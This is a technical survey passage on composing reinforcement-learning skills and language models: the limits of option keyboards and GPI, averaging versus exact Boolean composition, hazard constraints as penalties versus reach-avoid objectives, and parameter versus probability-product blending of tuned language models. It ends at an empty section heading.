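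The main guarantee, Theorem 4.3, is that the algorithm returns a library with no more policies than the convex coverage set, and a meta-policy that is optimal for every linear task. The proof assumes that training always finds an optimal library policy, and that it finds an optimal meta-policy whenever one exists. Training neural networks doesn't guarantee either. The theorem also covers only task vectors with no negative entries, so it doesn't apply when a user gives an object a negative weight to make the agent avoid it. The guarantee covers avoiding an object only if the designer included a feature that penalises that object.

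The theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller library either. Alegre and colleagues give the example of a world of separate corridors, where the best policy for each task vector goes down a different corridor. In that world, the library needs as many policies as the convex coverage set.

### A compromise that no weights select

A library can meet this standard and still be unable to produce a sensible compromise. Suppose a mining robot with one library policy stands at a fork with four paths. Each path ends the episode and yields some amount of two ores:

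| Weights | Iron path (1, 0) | Copper path (0, 1) | Way home (0, 0) | Mixed seam (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

The mixed seam never has the highest value in its row, and no other weights would change that. If we plot the four pairs as points, the seam lies inside the triangle formed by the other three:

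$$(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4\,(1,0) + 0.4\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(0,0)$$

For any weights, the value of the seam is therefore the same weighted average of the other three values. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number only when all three values are equal. Here that happens only when both weights are zero, and then all four paths tie.

Suppose the user needs both ores on the same trip to make an alloy, so the intended reward is the smaller of the two amounts. The seam is then worth 0.4 and every other path is worth 0, but the seam is the only path the keyboard can never choose. Barreto and colleagues had already noted that GPI cannot implement a strict "and", because each feature with a positive weight adds reward by itself.

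The loss depends on how rich the seam is and on what the alternatives are. With 0.6 of each ore, the seam would be worth 1.2 at equal weights, and the keyboard would select it. Without the way home, the keyboard would select the seam at weights of −1 and −1, because it has the smallest total of the three remaining paths.

Adding policies to the library would not help at this fork, because each path yields the same amounts whatever policy the robot follows. It might help in a longer task, because an action's successor features depend on what the agent does afterwards. For example, a policy that kept digging at the seam could raise the totals to 0.6 of each and move the point outside the triangle.

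Alegre and colleagues use a similar four-action example to prove the general result that, for some rewards, no meta-policy is optimal with any library. They also show that weights that vary with the state can represent every reward that depends only on the state, as long as no state has all its features at zero. These results are compatible because a reward can use different weights at the end of each path, but GPI has to compare all four paths at the fork using the same weights.

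The Option Keyboard Basis would not detect this problem while building its library, because it tests only linear tasks and the mixed seam is not the best choice for any of them. It would stop and correctly identify its library as optimal for every task vector.

The keyboard can still represent optimal policies for many non-linear rewards. By Theorem 4.5, it can do so if, in each state, the optimal policy takes an action that is optimal for some task vector. Collecting one object of each kind meets this condition, because the agent only has to head for the nearest A in some states and the nearest B in others, but the mixed seam does not. The theorem covers only what the keyboard can represent, so the meta-policy still needs training on the new reward.

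### What the experiments found

Alegre and colleagues tested the algorithm in four simulated environments, with 15 random seeds for each. They mainly compared it with SFOLS, a method from *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) that builds a convex coverage set one policy at a time and combines the policies with GPI. They also ran a version of their own algorithm that chose new training tasks at random. Every method had the same number of environment interactions per round, but the Option Keyboard Basis had to use half of its interactions on the meta-policy.

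In Minecart, a cart collects two ores and brings them to a base while saving fuel, which gives three reward features. The Option Keyboard Basis came close to optimal performance with only two or three library policies, and choosing tasks at random also worked well. In Highway, a car is rewarded for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane, and penalized for changing lanes. Choosing tasks at random did worse there, which suggests that testing the corner weights was worth the effort.

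In FetchPickAndPlace, a robot arm moves a block on a table, and each feature measures the block's distance from a different target location. Alegre and colleagues tested 2, 4, 6 and 8 features. As the number of features grew, their method's lead over SFOLS increased, while its lead over random task selection shrank. They explain that extra features make the keyboard itself more expressive, so it matters less which policies the library contains.

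These three experiments measured coverage as the average return over test tasks spread evenly across the allowed task vectors, so every test task lay inside the reward span. Only the fourth experiment, Item Collection, used a non-linear reward. The agent had to collect every item of one type on a 10-by-10 grid before touching any of the other type. After training on this reward, the keyboard solved the task, but DQN, a standard method that learns directly from the basic actions, did not. The task favoured the keyboard because its best policy follows one item-seeking policy and then another, as Theorem 4.5 requires. None of the four experiments included a compromise like the mixed seam.

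### Other ways to choose the policies

Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, showed that a much smaller library is sometimes enough, even without a meta-policy. For $n$ features, they train $n$ policies, each with a positive weight on its own feature and negative weights on the others, so the coffee policy seeks coffee and avoids food. If every policy can collect its own feature without touching the rest, and actions always have the same effect, GPI over these $n$ policies obtains the maximum total reward for every task vector, including those with negative weights.

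This doesn't contradict the exponential growth of the convex coverage set, because Alver and Precup leave out discounting. Without it, two policies that collect the same objects count as equally good even if one takes twice as long.

In their item-collecting experiment, they compared this library with the more usual one, in which each policy seeks one type of item and ignores the other, using the same features and composition rule for both. Their library did well on all 17 task vectors, while the usual one failed when one type had a positive weight and the other a negative weight. Adding up to three more policies to their library made no difference. The result fits the coffee-and-food experiment, in which neither library policy had learned to avoid anything.

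Alver and Precup also trained a meta-policy on two tasks outside the reward span: collecting all of one type before the other, and collecting whichever type was more plentiful. The meta-policy learned faster with their library than with the usual one and eventually matched DQN. Since DQN learned the first task in their study, its failure on a very similar task in the study by Alegre and colleagues may be due more to the training budget or setup than to the task's difficulty. The Option Keyboard Basis and Alver and Precup's library both solved that later version, and the Option Keyboard Basis did so sooner.

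The smaller library's main weakness is its assumptions. Alegre and colleagues object that features are often not independent in complex environments, and that actions often have uncertain effects. In Minecart, for example, features are not independent because the cart burns fuel at every step, so no policy can collect ore without affecting the fuel feature.

All of these methods start from features that a designer has chosen, which *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as one of the two main limitations of successor features. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, instead learn the features from recorded movement without any rewards. Their features are smooth patterns over the states, ordered from those that vary slowly between neighbouring states to those that vary quickly. If the system keeps the first $k$ patterns, the optimal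 value under the fitted reward differs from the true optimal value by at most

$$\frac{\|r\|_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}$$

where $\|r\|_G$ measures how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states, and $\lambda_{k+1}$ is a number that rises as the system keeps more patterns. A reward that changes gradually therefore needs few features, while a reward confined to one small spot needs many.

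A meta-policy then chooses new weights every five steps. Chandrasekar and Machado tested this on 12 tasks with simulated robots. With a single feature, the library contains only two behaviours, one that seeks high values of the feature and one that seeks low values. Switching between them still more than doubled the score of the best fixed weights on several tasks, though some of these gains look very large only because the fixed weights scored close to zero. With 50 features and one of the recorded datasets, the average gain was 72% for a two-legged walker, 26% for a four-legged robot and zero for a running cheetah. On a task that required collecting items in a fixed order, the learned features performed nearly as well as the Option Keyboard Basis, which used hand-designed features for the items.

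### Applying the test to a user's request

Theorem 4.2 looks like a remedy for silent approximation, since a system could run the test and warn the user whenever the keyboard cannot choose an action. This would work at the mining fork if the system were given the reward, which is the smaller of the two amounts. The best path that any weights can select is worth 0, so the seam has an advantage of 0.4, and the system can report that the keyboard cannot choose it.

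But the advantage is calculated from the true reward. If the miner had asked for equal amounts of iron and copper and the system had translated this into two equal weights, the seam would have an advantage of −0.2 and the library would pass the test. The same problem arises with the passenger who wants to drive fast without having to brace. The test can confirm that the library is ideal for the weights on speed and energy, but it can't detect that those weights leave out what the passenger cares about. Having the user score a few recorded trips would help, but the system would still have to guess the reward for unrecorded actions.

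The test also requires a meta-policy that has converged on the reward. Training one is often easier than learning the task from scratch, but every new request still takes time and interaction with the environment. Chandrasekar and Machado's results show that convergence is not a safe assumption. Their meta-policy could always have copied the best fixed weights, so it should never have done worse. But after 200,000 steps with 50 features, it scored 20% below the fixed weights when the cheetah had to walk backwards. They attribute such cases to the meta-policy failing to find the good weights in time. If the test were run at that point, it would give positive advantages to actions that the keyboard can already express.

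Errors in the estimated values cause a similar problem. Alegre and colleagues estimate advantages on a sample of recorded steps and average only the positive ones. Random errors alone can make some estimates positive, so the average can be above zero even when the library is sufficient. This matters less for the algorithm's main use of the average, which is to rank the task vectors and choose which to train on next. It would matter more if the average were used as a yes-or-no test of whether the library is sufficient.

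Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, describe a check that needs neither a reward nor a meta-policy. For each state, their system calculates the set of all feature totals that a policy can achieve. The user asks for particular totals, and the system checks whether they are in that set. If they aren't, Brantley and colleagues suggest that the system could raise an error, or give a warning and look for the closest totals it can achieve. At the mining fork, a request for 0.6 of each ore would trigger the warning, and the closest achievable totals would be 0.5 of each.

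This check requires an accurate model of the environment and a lot of computation, because an exact description of the set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps the system looks ahead. Brantley and colleagues therefore used approximations and tested them only on small problems, such as an 18-by-18 grid.

The totals are also averages, because the set includes policies that choose at random. A request for 0.4 of each ore passes the check. A miner can meet it by going to the mixed seam every time, or by taking the iron path on 40% of trips, the copper path on another 40%, and going home empty on the rest. The method allows either, so a miner who needs both ores on the same trip could end up with the second.

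## Reaching a goal while avoiding a hazard: constraints under averaged skills

Suppose a robot has separately learned to reach a goal and to avoid a hazard, and a user asks it to reach the goal without ever touching the hazard. A simple way to combine the two skills is to average their action values, as Haarnoja and colleagues proposed in 2018, but the robot may then go straight through the hazard. Sometimes this happens because the average overstates what the robot can achieve, an error that later work showed how to correct. At other times the average is accurate and the robot still crosses the hazard, because an averaged reward cannot represent a strict prohibition.

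### Two values that assume different futures

Suppose the robot stands at a fork where one path leads through the hazard and the other goes around it:

| Path | Value for reaching | Value for avoiding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | 10 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The composite takes the path with the higher average, which crosses the hazard.

The robot earns the 10 if it follows the reaching policy after its first step, and gets the −3 if it follows the avoiding policy instead. Suppose the hazard is three cells wide and the robot loses 3 in each cell. The avoiding policy would back out after one cell and lose 3, while the reaching policy would carry on and lose 9. No single policy earns the 10 and loses only 3. Carrying on is worth (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5, and backing out to take the detour is worth at most (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5. Both are below 3, so a robot that knew the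 true values would have taken the detour from the start.

Haarnoja and colleagues proved a limit on this error for policies that choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q)$. Let $Q_\Sigma$ be the average of the two values and $Q^*$ the value of the best policy for the averaged reward. Then

$$Q_\Sigma \ge Q^* \ge Q_\Sigma - C^*$$

where $C^*$ adds up, with discounting, how strongly the two policies disagree in future states. The measure of disagreement is the Rényi divergence, which is zero for identical policies and infinite for policies that have no action in common. A second sum, of $C^*$ over the states that the composite visits, limits how much reward the composite can lose.

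If the policies diverge by $d$ in every state, that limit is $\gamma^2 d/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $81d$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. Two policies that turn left 90% and 10% of the time diverge by about 1, so the limit is about 81, although rewards between 0 and 1 have a discounted total of at most 10. Haarnoja and colleagues accept that the limit is probably loose. It is still a useful guide to when averaging works, which is when the policies agree or when the choices that matter for one policy's task don't matter for the other's.

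The experiments mostly met that condition. In one simulation, a policy pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position and left the vertical position free, and another did the reverse. The averaged composites did as well as policies trained directly on the combined targets, or slightly better. On a real Sawyer robot arm, a policy for stacking Lego blocks hit an obstacle in all ten trials and completed the stack in three. A policy for avoiding the obstacle never completed the stack. The composite of these two policies avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

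That is an impressive result for two policies that had never been used together, but the avoiding policy's reward also included moving towards the target block, so both skills already moved the robot towards the same place. Ten trials are also too few to show that the robot never hits the obstacle. If it hit the obstacle in a quarter of trials, it would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision.

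### Correcting for disagreement

Hunt and colleagues call averaging "compositional optimism" and turned the error term into an exact correction. For two tasks with equal weights,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\right) - C(s,a)$$

$$C(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} \sqrt{\pi_1(a' \mid s')\,\pi_2(a' \mid s')}\; e^{-C(s',a')/\alpha}\right]$$

If the policies are identical everywhere, the sum equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and so is the correction. The less they overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger the correction. $C$ appears on both sides of the equation so that the correction also includes disagreement at later steps. The correction would be large for the path through the three-cell hazard, because one policy continues where the other turns back.

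In Hunt and colleagues' "tricky" test, neither trained policy visits the best place for the combined task. They also ran this test with a simulated arm that had to reach one of three targets. Averaging and GPI mostly led the arm to a target that served only one of the tasks, while the corrected values led it to the shared target. With a jumping ball, averaging failed and GPI largely succeeded, as they had with the simulated ant, although GPI's results depended noticeably on how random the policies were.

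For the correction, the system must also learn $C$ for each pair of policies and every possible weighting, which becomes much harder when it combines more than two tasks. A simpler version learns $C$ only for equal weights and rescales it for other weights. It did almost as well as the full correction in every test except the simplest one, a point moving on a plane, where it also needed the GPI value as a lower limit.

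A wide gap between the average and that lower limit, the GPI value, can serve as a warning sign even when the best policy is unknown. With exact values, the average is never below the true optimum and the GPI value is never above it. Liu and Ahmad (2023) explain in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control with Successor Feature-Based Concurrent Composition* that the errors go in opposite directions because combining each task's best value assumes the agent can achieve everything at once, while GPI assumes it can achieve only one task at a time. For the path through the three-cell hazard, the average is 3.5 and the GPI value is 0.5. For the detour, both are 3.

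### Why a weight is a price

If the hazard is only one cell wide, crossing it costs 3 and the robot still earns 10, so the average of 3.5 is correct. The averaged value and the GPI value are equal, so the correction is zero. Crossing is the best policy for the averaged reward, even though the user ruled it out.

The obvious response is to give the avoiding skill more weight. The last two columns show the averages when both skills count equally and when avoiding counts double:

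| Path | Reaching | Avoiding | Equal weights | Avoiding counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the hazard | 10 | −3 | 3.5 | 1.33 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Longer detour | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

Doubling the weight makes the robot take the original detour. If someone blocks that path, leaving only the longer detour, the robot crosses the hazard again, because the weight limits how long a detour it will take to avoid the hazard but doesn't forbid crossing it.

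A finite weight on avoiding can still be large enough to keep the robot off the hazard. If the goal is never worth more than 10 and an unsafe route is certain to touch the hazard, with a penalty of 3 per touch, a weight just over 10/3 is enough wherever a safe route with a non-negative reaching value exists. That weight can be too small when touching the hazard is a matter of chance. If a path along the edge is worth 10 but the robot slips into the hazard once in 1,000 trips, the expected penalty is only 0.003, and avoiding would need more than 1,333 times the weight of reaching before the robot chose the original detour. At that weight, an error of 0.01 in the avoiding value would outweigh the entire reward for reaching the goal. If the slip were half as likely, the required weight would double.

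*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result. When a certain safety margin is positive, a large enough finite penalty leads the learner to the best safe policy. As the margin shrinks to zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

*Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, accepts penalties for quantities that people want to trade off, but objects to using them for non-negotiable requirements. It instead defends keeping the constraint separate and adjusting its weight, called a multiplier, during training. In one comparison, 15 of 20 values worked as step sizes for adjusting the multiplier, but none of the 20 worked as a fixed penalty. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no solution can satisfy the constraint. A fixed weight provides no such warning, and if every route crosses the hazard, the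 robot takes the one that scores highest.

### Exact "and", "or" and "not"

Logical operations can combine tasks without averaging them. In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) define "and" as the minimum of two rewards, "or" as the maximum, and "not" as a reflection that swaps high and low rewards. They prove that applying the same operations to the learned values gives the optimal values for the new task, with no further training.

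Their agent learns a separate value for ending in each possible terminal state $g$, meaning a state where an episode can end. This extended value splits into two parts:

$$\bar{Q}_M(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

$G$ is the reward collected on the best route to $g$, and it is the same for every task. Only the final reward $r_M(g)$ depends on the task $M$. For "and", therefore,

$$\min\left(G + r_1,\; G + r_2\right) = G + \min(r_1, r_2)$$

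Averaging failed in the first example because the values corresponded to different futures. Here both tasks share a route to each terminal state, so there is no such mismatch to correct. The agent picks the action with the highest value over all terminal states.

In a four-room grid, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then solve all 16 logical combinations of these tasks, such as "top or left but not both". An agent that had learned from images to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares without further training. Averaging rewards, by contrast, gives partial credit for ending somewhere that satisfies only one of the two tasks.

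The exact result requires these conditions:

- All tasks share the same states, actions and terminal states, and the same rules for how actions change the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Rewards are not discounted, and they differ between tasks only at terminal states.
- For the full Boolean algebra, each terminal state has one of just two rewards, high or low.

The third condition excludes the original request in its natural form. A hazard in the middle of a route is not a terminal state, so an avoidance task cannot attach its own penalty to it. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that every task in the Boolean algebra amounts to a set of desired terminal states, and that two learned value functions are enough to build them all. The user can therefore choose where the agent may end up, but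 not the route it takes.

A designer could make the hazard terminal, so that touching it ends the episode. "The goal and not the hazard" then becomes a valid request, but even with an exact "and", an agent may prefer the hazard to a long route to the goal. In the experiments by Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, a desired terminal state earns 2, an undesired one earns −0.1, and each step subtracts 0.1. An agent would therefore choose to end in the hazard if the goal were more than 21 steps further away than the hazard. A much lower reward for undesired states would prevent this, and in a small deterministic world the designer can work out how low it has to be.

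*Skill Machines* (2022) extends the algebra to requests that unfold over time, such as visiting one place, then another, while always avoiding a third. The system adds a record of violated constraints to the state. The final state then includes whether the robot touched the hazard on the way, so "and" and "not" can express the requirement to avoid it. As with the missing feature for "one of each kind", someone has to define the constraint before training begins.

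Uncertain outcomes are harder to handle. Suppose an action leads to terminal state A or B with equal probability. It may be the best action if the user accepts either state but a poor one if the user accepts only A, so the two states can't be valued independently. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of desired states has a different best action. Ten terminal states could then require 1,023 different actions at the same spot, more than a small library could cover.

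In practice the losses can be mild. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the agent slip in their four-room grid, the composites stayed optimal or very close to it. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested a larger grid with 16 terminal states and slip probabilities of up to 0.5. Their composites were near-optimal when slips were rare and got worse as slips became more common. These tests measured average return, so a near-optimal score doesn't guarantee that the agent never ended in a forbidden place.

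### Blending skills inside the network

Another approach lets the weights depend on the situation, so that avoiding counts for more near the hazard. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Expansion and Composition in Parameter Space*, call their version PSEC. It starts from a frozen network and stores each skill as a small set of additional parameters, known as a LoRA module. If $W_0$ is a weight matrix of the frozen network and $\Delta W_i$ is the change that skill $i$ makes to it, the composite uses

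$$W(s) = W_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(s)\, \Delta W_i$$

A second network chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ from the current state. For the safety tests, one skill favoured reward and another safety. Liu and colleagues trained the second network on a few near-expert demonstrations that balanced the two. In a driving task, the network gave the safety skill more weight near obstacles and in turns, and shifted towards reward on clear, straight roads.

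They compared PSEC with versions that blended the skills later, either in the predicted noise of a diffusion policy or in the final actions. They also compared it with FISOR, an existing method for learning safe behaviour from recorded data. The scores are averages over nine driving tasks and eight tasks with simulated robots:

| Method | Driving reward | Driving cost | Robot reward | Robot cost |
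|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSEC | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Blended noise | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| Blended actions | 0.67 | 2.02 | 0.58 | 3.20 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The benchmark counts an average cost below 1 as safe, and PSEC met that standard in all 17 tasks. The two later blends earned more reward but had far higher costs, so it matters where the blending takes place. PSEC did better than FISOR on average in driving, but FISOR had a lower cost and at least as much reward in four of the eight robot tasks.

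However, requiring a cost below 1 still allows some violations, and the user asked for "never". PSEC's reported cost was zero in only three of the 17 tasks. In another it was 0.95, which the benchmark still counts as safe. PSEC also needs demonstrations of the balance it should strike, so a user with a new constraint would have to supply new ones.

### Composing under an explicit constraint

Weighted blending is still used, for example in *Compose Your Policies!*, but a high enough score from one policy can outweigh a low score from another. Other researchers have changed the objective. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the usual sum of costs with an objective that directly encodes reaching a target without failing on the way. It describes the sums as mere proxies, whose success depends on the layout of the environment.

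More recent work also requires the robot to stay safe after it reaches the goal. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) scores such a task by the smaller of two numbers, one for reaching and one for avoiding, so the score is positive only if both numbers are. At the fork, the path through the hazard would score −3 and the detour 0. Raising the reward at the goal from 10 to 1,000 would not change either score.

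Taking the minimum of two separately learned values would repeat the mistake of averaging, because each value would still assume its own policy. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combined task breaks down into simpler reaching and avoiding problems that a system can solve in turn. The avoiding problem has to inform the reaching one, because reaching the goal counts only if the robot can stay safe afterwards. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to longer logical requests and tests it on herding and delivery tasks with real drones and a four-legged robot.

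Even a correct combined value doesn't determine the robot's action at every step. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that the policy must sometimes switch to the value for the rest of the request, for example once the robot has reached the goal and only has to stay safe. The paper's system can also act as a filter while an ordinary task policy flies a small drone, changing the policy's commands to keep to the request.

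A library can also avoid the conflict by containing only safe skills. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that switching between such skills keeps the whole trip safe, provided a safe way forward exists from wherever each skill takes over. Imperfect skills weaken the guarantee gradually. If each violation carries a penalty of $K$ and each skill falls short of its best score by at most $\delta$, a trip that uses $m$ skills has at most $m\delta/K$ violations on average. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $m = 4$, the bound is one violation every five trips.

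*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee by using a backup policy. The task policy may take only actions that the backup policy certifies, meaning that the backup policy could still keep the robot safe afterwards. The task policy can be optimal within those limits, but it is the best safe policy overall only if the backup policy can certify the actions of the best safe policy. The certified behaviours therefore form another expressible set, which may exclude a safe route to the goal. The robot then avoids the hazard but takes a worse route or never arrives, and the user may not know that a better safe route existed.

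## Blending language models to set a precise trade-off

A weight sets how much one goal counts against another, so it is a poor way to forbid a robot from touching a hazard but seems better suited to a trade-off. Suppose a company has tuned one language model to give brief answers and another to give detailed ones, and a user asks for an equal balance of the two. Here the policy library consists of whole language models, and the request is a list of weights. Training a new model for every possible balance would cost too much, so researchers blend the models they already have. How close the blend comes to the requested balance depends on the composition rule, and some balances cannot be achieved with any weighting.

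### Two ways to blend

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers often tune it with a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgements to score answers.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) averages the parameters of several copies of one pretrained model, each tuned for a different reward. The blend has the parameters $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the copy tuned for reward $i$ and the shares $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The user can choose the shares after training, and the result is a single network that runs as fast as any of the copies.

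Averaging parameters need not produce a sensible average of behaviours, so Rame and colleagues state and test two hypotheses. The first is that the averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the copies' scores. The second is that the averaged networks cover all the best trade-offs. If so, for every weighted sum of the training rewards, some set of shares is optimal. Both hypotheses rely on the copies staying close to their common starting point.

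Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, instead raise each model's probability for a token to the power of that model's weight, multiply the results, and pick the token with the highest product. This method, called multi-objective decoding, requires running every model at every step, but the models can differ in size as long as they use the same tokens, whereas parameter averaging needs copies with the same structure and starting point.

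Parameter averaging, unlike mixing probabilities, can also depend on details that don't affect a model's behaviour. Some layers of a language model use two matrices only through their product, so reversing the signs of both leaves every answer unchanged. When Shi and colleagues did this in the last two layers of one model, the averaged network became noticeably worse, because matrices with opposite signs partly cancel when averaged.

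### The rule can decide whether the compromise wins

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the two models assign them these probabilities:

| Answer | Brief model | Detailed model | Equal product | Equal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.305 | 0.345 |
| Full page | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.305 | 0.345 |
| Short paragraph | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.377 | 0.30 |
| Table | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

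With equal weights, the product for the one-line answer is $\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.10} \approx 0.243$, and for the paragraph it is 0.30. The four products add up to about 0.796, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. The last column is the average, which gives the probability of each answer if a coin toss chose the model before each question. A system that always returns the most probable answer would return the paragraph under the product and one of the extremes under the average.

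Neither rule helps a user for whom a table would have been best. The product raises the table's probability from 0.01 to 0.013, but only because of the rescaling. The user gets a fluent paragraph and has no reason to suspect that the library lacked a better option.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that averaging whole-answer probabilities also limits how well a blend can score. Its expected score is the weighted average of the models' scores, so it can never exceed the best model's score. A product of the models' probabilities can score above the best model or below the worst. When Shi and colleagues mixed three models with nearly equal weights, the blend scored 55.7 on a reasoning test where none of the three scored above 49.4, but 22.0 on a coding test where the weakest scored 26.2.

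### Why the product is the right blend

Shi and colleagues derive the product from the way developers usually tune language models. A model that chases reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before tuning. For a given question, tuning then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

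where $y$ is a complete answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{1}{Z_r}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_r$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z_r$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

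$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z_r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

The same identity lets us recover each reward from its tuned model. If $\pi_i$ is optimal for $r_i$, then $r_i$ equals $\beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Putting the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$ into the formula for the optimum gives

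$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1 - \sum_i w_i} \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$$

When the weights add up to 1, the reference model drops out and leaves the product in the table.

This result assumes that all the models share a reference model and a value of $\beta$, and that tuning found the optimum. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) shows that without the last assumption, the product is still optimal, but for the rewards that the tuned models actually reflect, which may differ from the ones the developers chose. If the weighted sum of those implicit rewards is within $\varepsilon$ of the requested reward for every answer, up to a constant for each question, the product loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The corresponding bound for GPI includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is absent here because a whole answer counts as one step.

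The penalty is essential because without it each model would always return the answer that scores highest on its own reward. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards and four answers. The first answer scores 1 and −1, the second −1 and 1, the third 0 on both, and the fourth ½ on both, so the fourth is the best compromise. If the third and fourth swap scores, the best compromise changes but the two tuned models don't, so no rule that uses only those models can find it in both cases. Hunt and colleagues' "tricky" tasks had a similar structure. The tuned models in the table above still give different probabilities to answers they rarely choose, and the product uses those differences.

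Parameter averaging has no such guarantee. Shi and colleagues construct a tiny network with three answers and one reward for each. When the user's weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal network's internal scores for the three answers must rise in steps of 1/3. Averaging with shares $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ affects two layers that are multiplied together, so the scores become $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$, and no shares that add up to 1 produce those steps. But the loss is small in this case, because using the user's weights as the shares gives the favourite answer a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.45.

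### What breaks token by token

The derivation concerns whole answers, but computing $Z$ would mean adding up the products for every possible answer. In practice, the system applies the rule to one token at a time and rescales after each step, which changes the result.

Suppose two models both begin with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "No", they finish the same way. After "Yes", one model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.02 and 0.98. With equal weights, the product for each full "Yes" answer is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.084$, and for the "No" answer it is 0.4. After rescaling, "No" has a probability of 70% because the models agree on that answer.

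Token by token, "No" has a probability of only 40%. The system chooses the first token before the disagreement appears. After "Yes", it rescales two equally small products to 50% each, which hides the disagreement. For a given question, the two distributions are related by

$$\pi_{\text{whole}}(y) = \pi_{\text{token}}(y)\,\frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}$$

where $Z_t$ is the total that the system divides by at step $t$. The missing factor is closely related to the correction that Hunt and colleagues learned for robots.

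Chan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, a small language model, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities from the two prompts should favour physicists who also wrote books. Multiplying them token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next token after either prompt. The team then compared both kinds of product with a single prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. Across 200 completions, the single prompt's probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with those from the whole-answer product, but only 0.090 with those from the token-by-token product.

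Their remedy is to write several partial answers in parallel, reweight them to correct for the rescaling, and occasionally replace unpromising ones with copies of better ones. With enough partial answers, this approaches the whole-answer product, but each extra one requires more computation.

The error doesn't always matter. Hamidieh and colleagues took token-by-token samples from three blends of tuned models, each at two strengths, and reweighted them to match the whole-answer product. This changed the reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six cases, the whole-answer product was further than the token-by-token blend from a model trained directly on the combined reward. But the answers were at most 96 tokens long, and the models were lightly tuned copies of the same original, so the models may have disagreed less sharply than the physicist and author prompts.

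### A balance that no weighting selects

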